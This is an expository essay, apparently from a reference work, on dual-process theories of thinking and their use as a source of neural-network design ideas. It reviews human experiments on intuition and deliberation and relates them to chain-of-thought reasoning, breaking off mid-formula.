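# System 1 and System 2 in neural networks: dual-process theories as a source of architectural ideas

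## What are System 1 and System 2?

Dual-process theories are psychological theories that explain thinking by two kinds of processing, usually called System 1 and System 2. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made these names famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic and almost effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and it relies on working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Since the late 2010s, artificial intelligence researchers, most prominently Yoshua Bengio, have used this distinction as a source of ideas for building neural networks. How useful it is for this purpose depends partly on what psychologists meant by it, and they agree on this less than the popularity of the terms suggests.

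### The bat-and-ball problem

The standard illustration is a short arithmetic problem. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is $1.00 higher than that of the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Finding the right answer takes a line of algebra. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

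Kahneman and Shane Frederick introduced the bat-and-ball problem in a 2002 chapter and reported that almost everyone they asked felt an initial pull towards 10 cents. drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes their explanation that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents. The mistake can also be described as solving the wrong equation correctly. *Adieu Bias*, a 2024 study of French speakers, uses a version with 140 people in a park and 100 more adults than children. The correct equation is 100 + 2x = 140, which gives 20 children, but people seem to solve 100 + x = 140 and answer 40.

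Frederick (*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, 2005) made the bat-and-ball problem the first item of a three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. The second item asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. The third asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48. The answer is day 47, though many people say day 24. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them university students, in 35 studies. A third of them got no questions right, and 17% got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where scores were highest, fewer than half got all three right.

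Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the wrong answer comes to mind first. People who answered 5 cents had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, against 62% among those who answered 5 cents, so those who got it wrong also found it easier. And people did far better on a similar problem, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer comes to mind immediately there, so people have to work it out (the bagel costs 12 cents).

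Researchers disagree about what the Cognitive Reflection Test measures, since all three items involve arithmetic. Meyer, Attali and colleagues, including Frederick and Kahneman, found in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024) that scores predict a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgments better than ordinary maths tests do. They also built items that measure the same trait without any maths. Other researchers still think the test largely measures general ability.

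### What belongs to each system

In *Of 2 Minds*, a magazine reprint of the first chapter of his book, Kahneman's examples of System 1 include reading the words on a billboard, hearing hostility in a voice and knowing that 2 + 2 is 4. His examples of System 2 include filling out a tax form, parking in a narrow space and working out 17 × 24. The effort of the multiplication is visible in a person's pupils, which widen during the work and shrink when the person finds the answer (408) or gives up. Nobody can safely do this multiplication while turning left into dense traffic. People cannot switch off System 1. Someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion and found them equal will still see one as longer.

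His list for System 1 includes both inborn and learned abilities. A chess master finds a strong move at a glance because years of practice have made the search unnecessary. A task can therefore move from slow to fast processing with practice, and fast processing is not necessarily simple.

Evans and Stanovich, two of the theory's main defenders, give the fullest list of properties in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). The table below follows their list, except for the row on effort, which comes from Evans's earlier review, *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (2008).

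| Property | System 1 | System 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Does not need it | Needs it | Defining |
| Control | Runs by itself once something triggers it | Can set the actual situation aside and simulate others | Defining |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Typical |
| Effort | Low | High | Typical |
| Awareness | Nonconscious | Conscious | Typical |
| Capacity | Large, many things in parallel | Small, one thing after another | Typical |
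| Answers | Biased | Correct by the rules of logic or probability | Typical |
| Link with general ability | None | Higher ability, better results | Typical |

Evans and Stanovich hold that only the first two rows of the table define the distinction, and that the remaining properties often accompany them but need not. They consider it a fallacy to infer that a quick answer came from automatic processing, or to attribute every bias to automatic processing and every right answer to deliberation. Their second defining feature, cognitive decoupling, is the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. A person uses it when supposing that the ball costs 10 cents and then checking what follows. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* adds that many critics have mistaken long lists of descriptive words for a full theory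 in which all the properties must occur together.

Even the bat-and-ball problem fits the table imperfectly. Frederick and Andrew Meyer returned to it in 2023 with 59 studies and more than 70,000 participants. Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that they found signs that most people reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 and are often aware of having done so, which makes the process hardly nonconscious. Nearly half of the online participants still answered 10 cents after the experimenters told them it was wrong, so any reflection the warning prompted did not override their intuition.

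### Where the terms came from

Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, begin the history of dual-process theories with Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) and also mention Plato's division of the soul. But Kant's distinction between knowledge from experience and knowledge independent of it is about where knowledge comes from, and has little to do with speed or effort.

The modern theories date from the 1970s. Peter Wason, a British psychologist, had devised a puzzle with four cards showing, for example, A, D, 3 and 7, and a rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 could break the rule. Most people choose the A and the 3, or the A alone. In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans published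 a paper on this task that, by Evans's account, was the first to use the term "dual processes" in its title. They found that people tended to pick whichever cards the rule mentioned, then explained their choices as attempts to prove it true or false. Wason and Evans concluded that this conscious reasoning was a justification after the fact. The idea that deliberation corrects intuition became prominent later.

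A separate line of work dealt with perception and attention. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin had people memorise a few target characters and then watch for them in a rapid series of displays. Psychology Software Tools, which sells a version of the experiment, describes displays of one to four characters that last between 40 and 200 milliseconds. Spotting a number among letters is considerably easier than spotting a letter among other letters. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, argued that the first task uses automatic detection and the second uses controlled search, which are different kinds of process. They also traced how people learn to detect a target automatically. In this tradition, automatic processes typically began as controlled ones. Theories of reasoning need a broader account because they also have to cover intuitions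 that no one ever worked out deliberately.

Keith Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral names that would not favour any one theory. Frederick credits them to a 2000 paper by Stanovich and Richard West, and Kahneman also credits the two researchers. Stanovich and Evans have since abandoned the labels. They point out that the singular "System 1" is misleading because it covers many different processes in the brain, from face recognition to practised habits. They returned to the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which distinguish two kinds of processing without specifying how many systems carry them out.

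Researchers disagree about whether so many names stand for the same thing. Güss and Powell wrote short definitions of nine pairs of terms, used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each definition into a vector, and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning identical in direction. Definitions on the same side of the divide scored between 0.73 and 0.97, and they concluded that the terms describe much the same thing. But they never compared fast terms with slow ones, so we can't tell whether the fast side's average of 0.87 is high for definitions of this sort. Evans reviewed the theories themselves and came close to the opposite view. He found one fairly coherent idea on the deliberate side and several unrelated ones on the automatic side, and he allowed that a sceptic might reduce the whole scheme to a single working memory "and everything else".

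Kahneman writes in his book that the two systems are "fictitious characters" and that no single part of the brain is home to either. In *Two Systems in the Mind*, the text of a prize lecture, Kahneman (2012) apologises to his colleagues for the terms but defends them because people find it easier to think about agents than about abstract categories. A sentence such as "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand for the facts that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort and widens the pupils. He offers it as a description, not an explanation, which is reasonable for a writer but less helpful to an engineer, who needs to know how the products are calculated.

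### Which comes first, and what starts the other

Theorists also differ over how the two kinds of processing combine. In a default-interventionist model (Evans's term), automatic processing supplies an answer first, and deliberation may then revise it. Evans, Stanovich, Kahneman and Frederick all hold versions of this view. On this view, 10 cents comes to mind first in the bat-and-ball problem, and people reach 5 cents only if they check that answer carefully instead of casually accepting it. In a parallel-competitive model, which Steven Sloman proposed in 1996, both kinds of processing start together, each reaches its own answer, and the person has to settle any conflict between them. Sloman emphasized cases in which people feel drawn to two contradictory answers at once.

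A parallel-competitive design runs slow processing on every problem and needs a rule for settling disagreements. A default-interventionist design avoids running it on every problem, but needs a switch to start or continue slow processing when quick processing is inadequate. Kahneman describes two such triggers, the absence of any quick answer (as with 17 × 24) and surprise. Neither is present in the bat-and-ball problem, where a wrong answer comes quickly and feels right, so a switch that responds only to felt difficulty will miss errors of this kind.

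### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W, adds a constant term b and applies a simple non-linear function f, giving the output f(Wx + b). The next layer takes that output as its input. Training runs the network on examples and changes the weights a little each time to reduce the error. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a standard network, the amount of arithmetic in a pass depends on the size of the network and the length of the input, not on the difficulty of the question, so 2 + 2 gets as much as 17 × 24 if the inputs are equally long. One way to vary this amount is to use a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back through the same weights and can therefore take more steps without having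 more weights.

Attention in neural networks is a calculation that lets a network draw on different parts of its input in different cases. For each position in a text, the network scores the relevance of every position it has access to, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the information at those positions. This has little in common with the scarce human attention that Kahneman writes about, because the network does it for all positions in parallel. A transformer is a network that stacks attention layers and ordinary layers. Most language models are transformers that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), add it to the text and run again.

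That loop makes a chain of thought possible. If a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, every token requires another forward pass, and each pass uses the earlier tokens as input. The text serves as a scratchpad, and a longer one means more computation for the same question. A model is in direct mode when it replies at once and in thinking mode when it writes a chain of thought first. Developers usually train the thinking mode by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and training changes the weights so that similar attempts become more likely.

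Researchers run ablations to find out which part of a network is responsible for a result. They remove or replace one component, keep the rest, and measure the loss. A fair test also holds size and computation equal. If a two-part network beats a one-part network with half as many weights, the extra weights may be the whole reason.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of System 1 and System 2 in AI often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people have two systems. Psychologists have to settle that with human subjects, and far more of them support the weaker claim that people have two kinds of processing than the claim that the brain has two systems.

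Another claim, this one about engineering, is that machines would benefit from having two systems. Controlled comparisons between designs can test it. It could be true even if the psychology is wrong, because using a procedure that needs little computation, with a more demanding one in reserve, makes sense for any device whose computation takes time and energy. The psychology could also be right without the claim being true, since human deliberation works within a very small working memory and a computer need not share that limit.

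Neither a designer's diagram nor behaviour alone can establish that a particular machine has two systems. An engineer may label a module "System 2", but training may leave it doing something else. Suppose a language model answers the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents in direct mode and 5 cents in thinking mode. It has behaved like a hasty person and then like a careful one, but the same weights produced both answers, and the second took more passes. On Evans and Stanovich's definition, the extra time would not show that the model has a System 2. One would have to look for a limited workspace that the slow answer depends on, and for an ability to reason from a supposition while keeping it separate from what the model treats as true.

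## Does the human evidence support two kinds of thinking?

Psychologists test for two kinds of processing by giving people problems on which quick and careful answers should differ, then limiting the time or working memory available for careful thought. These experiments support the modest claim that some answers depend on working memory much more than others do. They count against the popular version of the theory, in which intuition produces errors and deliberation corrects them.

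### Belief bias, memory load and deadlines

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk" is valid, but many people reject it because they know whales can't walk. This is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. According to *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard established in 1983 that the bias is stronger for invalid arguments than for valid ones.

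Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, analysed the answers of 94 psychology students who were told to judge short arguments only by whether the conclusion followed. One argument had the premises that angry cats purr and that a particular cat was angry, and concluded that it would purr. Students accepted 82% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments the figures were 72% and 49%. Believability therefore changed acceptance rates by about 25 percentage points, and validity changed them by 10 or less.

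Dube, Rotello and Heit suggested in 2010 that a believable conclusion may only make people more willing to accept an argument, without affecting how well they reason. Trippas, Handley and Verde tested this in *The SDT model of belief bias*, using a method that separates accuracy from general willingness to accept. They found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

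But a single process could weigh belief and logic together, so belief bias alone does not show that there are two. Better evidence comes from experiments that load working memory. De Neys, in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), measured the working memory of 308 first-year psychology students and then gave them eight syllogisms. Logic and belief pointed to different answers in four of them (conflict problems) and to the same answer in the other four (no-conflict problems). Before each syllogism, about two thirds of the students saw a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds and had to reproduce its dots after answering. Some saw three dots in a row, which are easy to remember, and others saw four scattered dots, which take up working memory.

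Remembering the dots made no difference to performance on no-conflict problems. On conflict problems, students who had to remember the scattered pattern did worse than students with nothing to remember. The drop was 13% in the third of students with the largest working memories, 16% in the middle third and 22% in the lowest third. If the dots had merely disturbed people's reading, performance would have fallen on both kinds of problem. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant, but the students with the smallest working memories clearly did worse when they had to remember the dots, so they too must have been deliberating when nothing distracted them. A single process could still explain these results, since a hard task usually suffers more than an easy one when attention is short.

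Deadlines have a similar effect. In a 2005 experiment with syllogisms, people given 10 seconds to answer showed considerably more belief bias and made considerably fewer logically correct decisions than people with no deadline. Across many kinds of problem, though, the loss of accuracy is moderate. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) cites one of the largest studies of reasoning bias (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020), in which limits on deliberation lowered average accuracy from 62% to 52%. An accuracy of 52% is still high if correct answers are supposed to require deliberation.

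### The two-response method

Experiments with deadlines and memory loads do not show whether people have an intuitive answer before they deliberate. Someone who takes a long time to reach the right answer may have corrected a wrong intuition, or may have started deliberating immediately and never considered the wrong answer. To find out, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a method in 2011 in which participants answer the same problem twice.

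Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used the method with 419 people in four online experiments. In a typical problem, participants first saw the names of two groups in a study, such as engineers and boxers. Two seconds later they saw a one-word description of one member of the study, such as "strong". After another two seconds they saw the size of each group, 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and were asked which group the person more likely belonged to. They had to click on the first answer that came to mind and rate their confidence in it. They then saw the same problem again and could take as long as they liked over a final answer.

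There are 199 engineers for every boxer, so "boxer" is the better guess only if a boxer is more than 199 times as likely as an engineer to be described as strong. The stereotype still inclines people towards "boxer". Participants also judged syllogisms, and half of the problems of each type were conflict problems.

The four experiments differed in how hard they made it to deliberate before the first answer. One relied on instructions alone. Another set a three-second deadline, because a separate group had needed an average of 2.9 seconds just to read a base-rate problem and click, and 2.6 seconds for a syllogism. A third made people remember four scattered dots, and the last combined the deadline with the dots, which people had to keep remembering until they gave their final answer. The results hardly varied between experiments, and if anything the share of answers that were right both times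 was slightly higher when people had to remember the dots. The table gives the averages for conflict problems.

| First answer, final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right, right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Of the correct final answers, 74.8% on base-rate problems and 87.6% on syllogisms followed a first answer that was already correct. Individuals were fairly consistent. About 60% of participants showed the same pattern on every conflict base-rate problem they completed, and about 35% did so on the syllogisms. The classic sequence of a wrong intuition followed by a correction was rare. Only about 15% of wrong first answers to base-rate problems, and 11% of those to syllogisms, were corrected.

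There were only two options, so some first answers must have been lucky guesses. But guessing cannot explain the whole pattern, because people who guessed would do equally well on conflict and no-conflict problems, whereas first answers to no-conflict problems were right 93% of the time for base rates and 77% for syllogisms. De Neys reports that later two-response studies found the same thing with the bat-and-ball problem, where people whose final answer is 5 cents often gave that answer at the start.

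*Thinking in Vain* (Beucler and colleagues, 2026), which pooled reasoning data from 2,428 people, also found that longer deliberation did not substantially increase the correction of errors among highly biased participants. Beucler and colleagues propose that people gather evidence until they have enough to answer but give the stereotype too much weight throughout, so more time mostly brings more evidence with the same slant. *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)* (Beucler and De Neys, 2026), an overview of this research, reports that telling people to stop and think produces only weak gains, and that paying them well for right answers helps little and sometimes hurts.

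### Are the fast right answers logical?

People who give the wrong answer often seem to sense that something is wrong. In conflict-detection studies, they take longer and feel less confident when they get a conflict problem wrong than when they get a no-conflict problem right. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler (2025) tested a question that needs no arithmetic or logic: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark? Most people say two and overlook that it was Noah. They were less confident in this answer than in their correct answers to ordinary questions, even when they had to give it under a deadline and a memory load.

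De Neys and others take such results as evidence of logical intuitions, which are quick, effortless responses that agree with logic or probability. On this view, a biased person has a correct intuition that loses to a stronger wrong one. But doubt and delay can also arise without logic. In *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, Valerjev and Dujmović (2023) set two stereotypes against each other. For instance, they described someone as both very tall and very intelligent and asked whether the person was a basketball player or a mathematician, in a group with equal numbers of each. Conflict made no difference in their first experiment. In the second, which controlled the strength of the stereotypes better, it made people slower and less confident. Conflict detection therefore shows that two responses are competing, and neither has to be logical.

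Two papers from 2025 cast further doubt on the idea that people have logical intuitions. In one, Kosourikhina and Handley studied arguments such as "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." This is invalid, because the same form would prove that humans are flowers. The researchers gave students abstract versions with made-up words and allowed seven seconds for each. Students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the main task, they were also more confident about invalid arguments with believable conclusions (72 out of 100) than about those with unbelievable ones (66). If they had detected conflicts between belief and logic, they should have been less confident when the conclusion was believable, because that is where the two disagree. The result makes sense if people's quick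 intuition is that such arguments are valid, since that intuition conflicts with belief only when the conclusion is unbelievable.

What might that intuition consist of? Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, propose that people check whether the parts of the conclusion match the parts of the premises. Their starting point was a well-known result. When experimenters ask people to ignore logic and say only whether a conclusion is believable, people still find the conclusions of valid arguments more believable, as if they couldn't help checking the logic. In many experiments, however, valid arguments also happen to have matching parts. Ghasemi and colleagues separated the two with arguments that match but are invalid, such as "If John is hungry then he has eaten too little. John has eaten too little. Therefore, John is hungry." (He might have eaten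 too little because he is ill and has no appetite.)

In their second experiment, they taught 130 students which forms of argument are valid, and three quarters eventually scored at least 90% on a test. Before the training, when students judged validity, they accepted invalid arguments with matching parts 93 percentage points more often than invalid arguments without them. Afterwards the gap was 21 points. When the same students judged believability, the gap averaged 55 points and the training did not reliably change it. If intuitive logic had caused the believability gap, better logic should have narrowed it. Logic may still have some influence on these judgments, since the gap between valid and invalid versions of truly logical arguments was larger, at 72 points.

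A single short lesson may not be enough to retrain an intuition, but Ghasemi and colleagues see short training as a way to activate rules that people already know, and there is evidence that this can work. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) used the two-response method and found that a short training favoured logical over stereotypical intuitions on base-rate problems and on conjunction problems, in which people wrongly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

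Base rates may be a better candidate for quick, sound intuitions than formal arguments. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, asked 45 students to estimate the probability that someone belonged to a group, sometimes from the numbers alone and sometimes from the stereotype alone. When the two disagreed, the students followed the instructions less closely, whether they were supposed to ignore the numbers or the stereotype. But they had no deadline and took six to eight seconds on average, so they may have deliberated. Comparing base rates such as 995 and 5 is also much easier than checking a conditional argument. The two-response results are still solid evidence that fast answers are often right, but they do not show that people reach those answers by a fast version of a logician's reasoning. An intuition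 that relies on matching will fail whenever matching and validity give different answers.

### Can some answers come only from deliberation?

De Neys mainly criticizes the exclusivity assumption, the claim that some answers can come only from intuition and others only from deliberation. Theorists generally did not apply it to easy questions, such as whether 9 is more than 1, but to conflict problems, where the correct answer was supposed to require deliberation. De Neys finds the same assumption in theories of morality and cooperation. The moral theories attribute the judgment that one may sacrifice one person to save five to deliberation. Researchers on cooperation disagree about whether people are intuitively selfish or generous, but agree that deliberation produces the opposite. In both fields, two-response studies show that people who end with the supposedly deliberate choice have usually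 made it in their first answer. He also argues that theories that assume exclusivity cannot adequately explain what starts deliberation.

De Neys admits that the experiments cannot settle the matter. Dual-process theories do not specify how short a deadline or how heavy a memory load must be to rule out deliberation, so a defender of exclusivity can always say that people deliberated a little before their first answer. De Neys replies that the original evidence for exclusivity came from the same kinds of deadlines and loads, and that making them stricter typically does not change the results. This is fair, but it also means that neither side has a measure of deliberation that the other must accept.

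Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, defend exclusivity with evidence from mindreading, the ability to work out what other people believe. In a 1994 study by Clements and Perner, three-year-olds watched someone who had a false belief about where an object was. They looked towards the place where that person would go, but when asked, they named the wrong place. Eye movements and spoken answers therefore seem to come from different processes. In 2013, Low and Watts looked for a signature limit, a characteristic error that only one of the processes would make. Children and adults looked in the right direction when the false belief was about an object's location, but in the wrong direction when it was about the object's identity, meaning whether what seem to be two things are really one. Spoken answers improved with age as usual. If even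 adults' fast process makes this error, there are some answers it cannot produce.

De Neys holds that practice can make almost any slow process fast. Low and colleagues reply that although practice may produce some fast process that can give the answer, this doesn't show that a particular existing fast process can give it. Their logic is sound, but the data are less secure. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to replicate four influential mindreading tasks based on where people look. Only one replicated reliably, and it too failed once they removed flaws in its design.

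Other commentators want to narrow the claim. Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, distinguishes producing an answer from choosing it. Intuition might produce both 10 cents and 5 cents, while deliberation remains much more likely to choose 5 cents. Dewey recommends that researchers classify answers as probably intuitive or probably deliberate and then check the classification. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, thinks De Neys still makes the deeper mistake, because experiments in which one process interferes with another reveal little about what the second process can do on its own. This objection applies to much of the evidence on both sides.

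The most radical commentary agrees with De Neys that intuitive processes start and monitor deliberation, and adds that they also carry it out. On this view, System 2 is System 1 run repeatedly on its own outputs. Someone working out 17 × 24 breaks it into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds these to get 408. Each step is easy enough for a quick process, and its result, written down or held as inner speech, becomes input for a later step. Deliberation is slow because it takes many steps, and it needs working memory to hold the intermediate results. People can report their reasoning because they remember the words or images they used.

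This account explains why memory load impairs reasoning without assuming that the brain has a separate reasoning system. It is also compatible with a weak form of exclusivity, since a single quick step may not be able to reach what a long series of them can. Its main weakness is that it makes few claims that conflict with rival accounts, because nearly everyone accepts that deliberation uses automatic processes such as reading and recalling facts. If it is right, though, an engineer who wanted to copy human deliberation would not need a second network, and a fast network that can store its intermediate results might be enough.

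### Do the properties belong together?

Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that the properties usually used to distinguish the two systems, such as slow, conscious, controlled and rule-based, often occur separately. If they do, there is no reason to sort processes into just two groups. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made the same argument in 2018 in *The Mythical Number Two*. They argued that nobody had shown that whether a process is conscious, intentional, efficient or controllable goes together. A practised typist, for example, presses keys intentionally but with hardly any effort. Four yes-or-no features allow sixteen combinations, and a theory of two types has to explain why only two of them matter.

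Evans and Stanovich concede most of the facts. They had helped create the problem by grouping many theories under one pair of headings, which they say "seemed a good idea at the time". In 2006 Evans had also found mismatches, such as that automatic processing does not always take place in the older parts of the brain and that rules can be concrete as well as abstract. But they consider the objection a straw man because it treats every property as necessary, while their definition includes only working memory and cognitive decoupling. They regard the other properties as correlates, and argue that a few exceptions do not refute a correlation. Evans and Stanovich made a similar reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, together with De Neys, Gordon Pennycook and Valerie Thompson.

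The reply works, but it makes the theory much less informative. Evans, in *In two minds*, had described two minds in one brain, an ancient one shared with other animals and a recent, distinctively human one that allows abstract thought. Automatic processing now becomes whatever does not need working memory, a category broad enough to include face recognition and a chess master's intuition. If an answer came quickly, we can no longer infer much about whether it was unconscious, biased or ancient in origin.

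### Would one kind of process be enough?

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments do not differ in kind, because both follow rules. An intuitive rule might be "choose the name you recognise", and a deliberate one might be a formula. Evans and Stanovich reply that neither of them now defines the two types by whether they follow rules. A related objection is that thinking varies along a continuum from casual to careful. Evans and Stanovich accept this for styles of deliberate thinking, which they call modes, but maintain that deliberation is still distinct from automatic processing.

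Rachel Stephens and her colleagues have tested this question with a statistical method called state-trace analysis. If a single quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, drives two different judgments, each can respond to it in its own way, but a condition that raises one judgment should never lower the other. If the two judgments move in opposite directions across conditions, at least two quantities must be involved. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, Stephens's group showed that a single quantity could explain many findings that others had taken as proof of two processes.

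The same test gave the opposite result in the training study, which Stephens co-wrote. Judgments of validity and believability did not rise and fall together in either experiment, and a model with a single quantity fitted the data badly. This is a problem for the simplest one-process theories, but it does not establish the dual-process distinction, because people may draw on different information to answer different questions even if they process it in the same way. Ghasemi and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory and say only that distinct processes may underlie the two judgments.

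De Neys regards the dispute as separate from his case against exclusivity, which applies to both camps. Both accept that people sometimes answer immediately and sometimes after effort, but they disagree about whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. The load experiments show that the difference is real, but they cannot settle that disagreement.

### The findings that failed to replicate

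Some well-known research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has not held up. One chapter relies heavily on social priming, the idea that slight cues can change people's behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous example, from 1996, students who had worked with words linked to old age walked more slowly down a corridor. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and timed the walkers with infrared sensors, they found no effect. In the Many Labs project of 2014, which repeated 13 experiments in 36 samples of participants, a faint picture of money did not influence people's attitudes as expected. Kahneman wrote in 2017 that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies", meaning studies with too few participants to give reliable results.

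The book also describes ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited resource, so that people who have just resisted a temptation have less willpower for the next task. A 2016 replication by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,100 participants, found an effect close to zero. A larger 2021 project with 36 laboratories also found very little effect.

The distinction between two kinds of processing doesn't depend on ego depletion or social priming. Working memory limits what a person can do at a given moment, and De Neys's dot patterns interfere with reasoning while people are remembering them. That result doesn't require a supply of willpower that runs down over the following minutes. Without social priming, there is less evidence that System 1 steers behaviour unnoticed, but people still read words automatically and are still tempted to answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem.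 Some of Kahneman's own findings have replicated well. Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, was stronger in the Many Labs project than in the original study.

The results on cooperation matter more for dual-process theory because they come from the same time-pressure methods. Early experiments suggested that people who decide quickly are more generous, but De Neys lists several failures to confirm such effects. A 2019 meta-analysis by David Rand, a leading proponent of the idea, found that encouraging intuition or limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by only 3.1 percentage points on average. This weakens the claim that generosity belongs to one system, but it doesn't affect the evidence that holding things in memory interferes with certain kinds of reasoning.

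### What brain imaging adds

In a 2003 study, Vinod Goel and Raymond Dolan scanned people while they judged syllogisms. A region in the right prefrontal cortex was more active when people gave the logically correct answer against their beliefs, and a lower, more central part of the prefrontal cortex was more active when they answered according to their beliefs. De Neys, Oshin Vartanian and Goel found a similar division in 2008 using base-rate problems. When the base rates conflicted with a stereotype, the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to errors and conflicts, was active even if people gave the stereotyped answer. A right prefrontal region became more active only when they resisted the stereotype.

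These findings fit the idea that people often detect a conflict without resolving it. They do not locate either system in the brain, because the anterior cingulate responds to difficulty in many tasks, and greater activity in a region could mean that the same process is working harder. Research on choices between money now and money later illustrates the risk of inferring separate systems from brain activity. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported that separate brain systems valued immediate and delayed rewards, which looked like a conflict between impulse and deliberation. Three years later Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher found that activity in several of the regions supposedly devoted to immediate rewards tracked how much a person valued a reward, whether it came now or months later.

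Circularity is also a problem, which Dewey illustrates with a 2001 study of moral judgment by Joshua Greene and colleagues. To find the brain regions for moral intuition and moral deliberation, they first had to decide which judgments were intuitive and which were deliberate. If they sorted the judgments wrongly, as Dewey believes, the scans show differences between two sets of judgments but not between two kinds of thinking.

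## When is it worth having two modes, and what should trigger the switch?

A person who can answer immediately or think first needs a way to decide which to do. Psychologists have mostly asked how people make this decision. Computer scientists and neuroscientists have also asked how anyone should make it, and whether a second way of thinking is worth having, given the time and computation it takes to run it and to choose when to use it.

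### A puzzle about noticing mistakes

If intuition can offer only 10 cents as the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem, and only deliberation can reach 5 cents, then people can discover that 10 cents is wrong only by deliberating. So they can't start deliberating because they know it is wrong. De Neys argues that this circularity undermines nearly every traditional account of the switch.

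Theorists have proposed several accounts of what triggers the switch to deliberation. Kahneman, like Stanovich and West, describes System 2 as monitoring System 1's answers and stepping in when the two systems conflict, but they can't conflict until System 2 has already worked on the problem. Kahneman also suggests that System 2 normally runs in a low-effort mode that can lead to more effort. De Neys replies that if low effort is enough to reveal the mistake, the correct answer never needed hard deliberation, and if it isn't enough, the extra effort never starts. Evans has proposed a third kind of process that compares the two answers, but it couldn't do so until deliberation had produced its answer. Sloman's model runs both systems in parallel and so needs no switch, but people would have to hold back each quick answer until the slow one arrived. Another possibility is that people deliberate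 only when they have no intuition or someone tells them to. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it cannot explain how some people, unprompted, solve problems where the two systems conflict.

His reply to the low-effort proposal is weaker than the others, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Adding up the prices is enough to rule out 10 cents, whereas finding 5 cents takes algebra. A brief routine check could therefore catch the error without supplying the correct answer. But many reasoning problems have no such easy check. In the problem about engineers and boxers, no simple sum shows that "boxer" is the worse guess.

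### Competing intuitions

De Neys proposes that the decision to deliberate is itself intuitive and depends on conflict between intuitions. This requires intuition to produce the right answer as well as the tempting one, which is why he gives up the exclusivity assumption. In one of his examples, a person can win a prize by drawing a red marble from either of two trays. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, which gives a 10% chance of winning. The large tray holds 100, nine of them red, which gives a 9% chance. Many people want the large tray because nine red marbles seem better than one. But people have also practised fractions for years at school, so the small tray may seem right just as quickly. The strength of each intuition depends mainly on practice.

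De Neys gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1, written I1 and I2, and defines uncertainty as

U = 1 − |I1 − I2|

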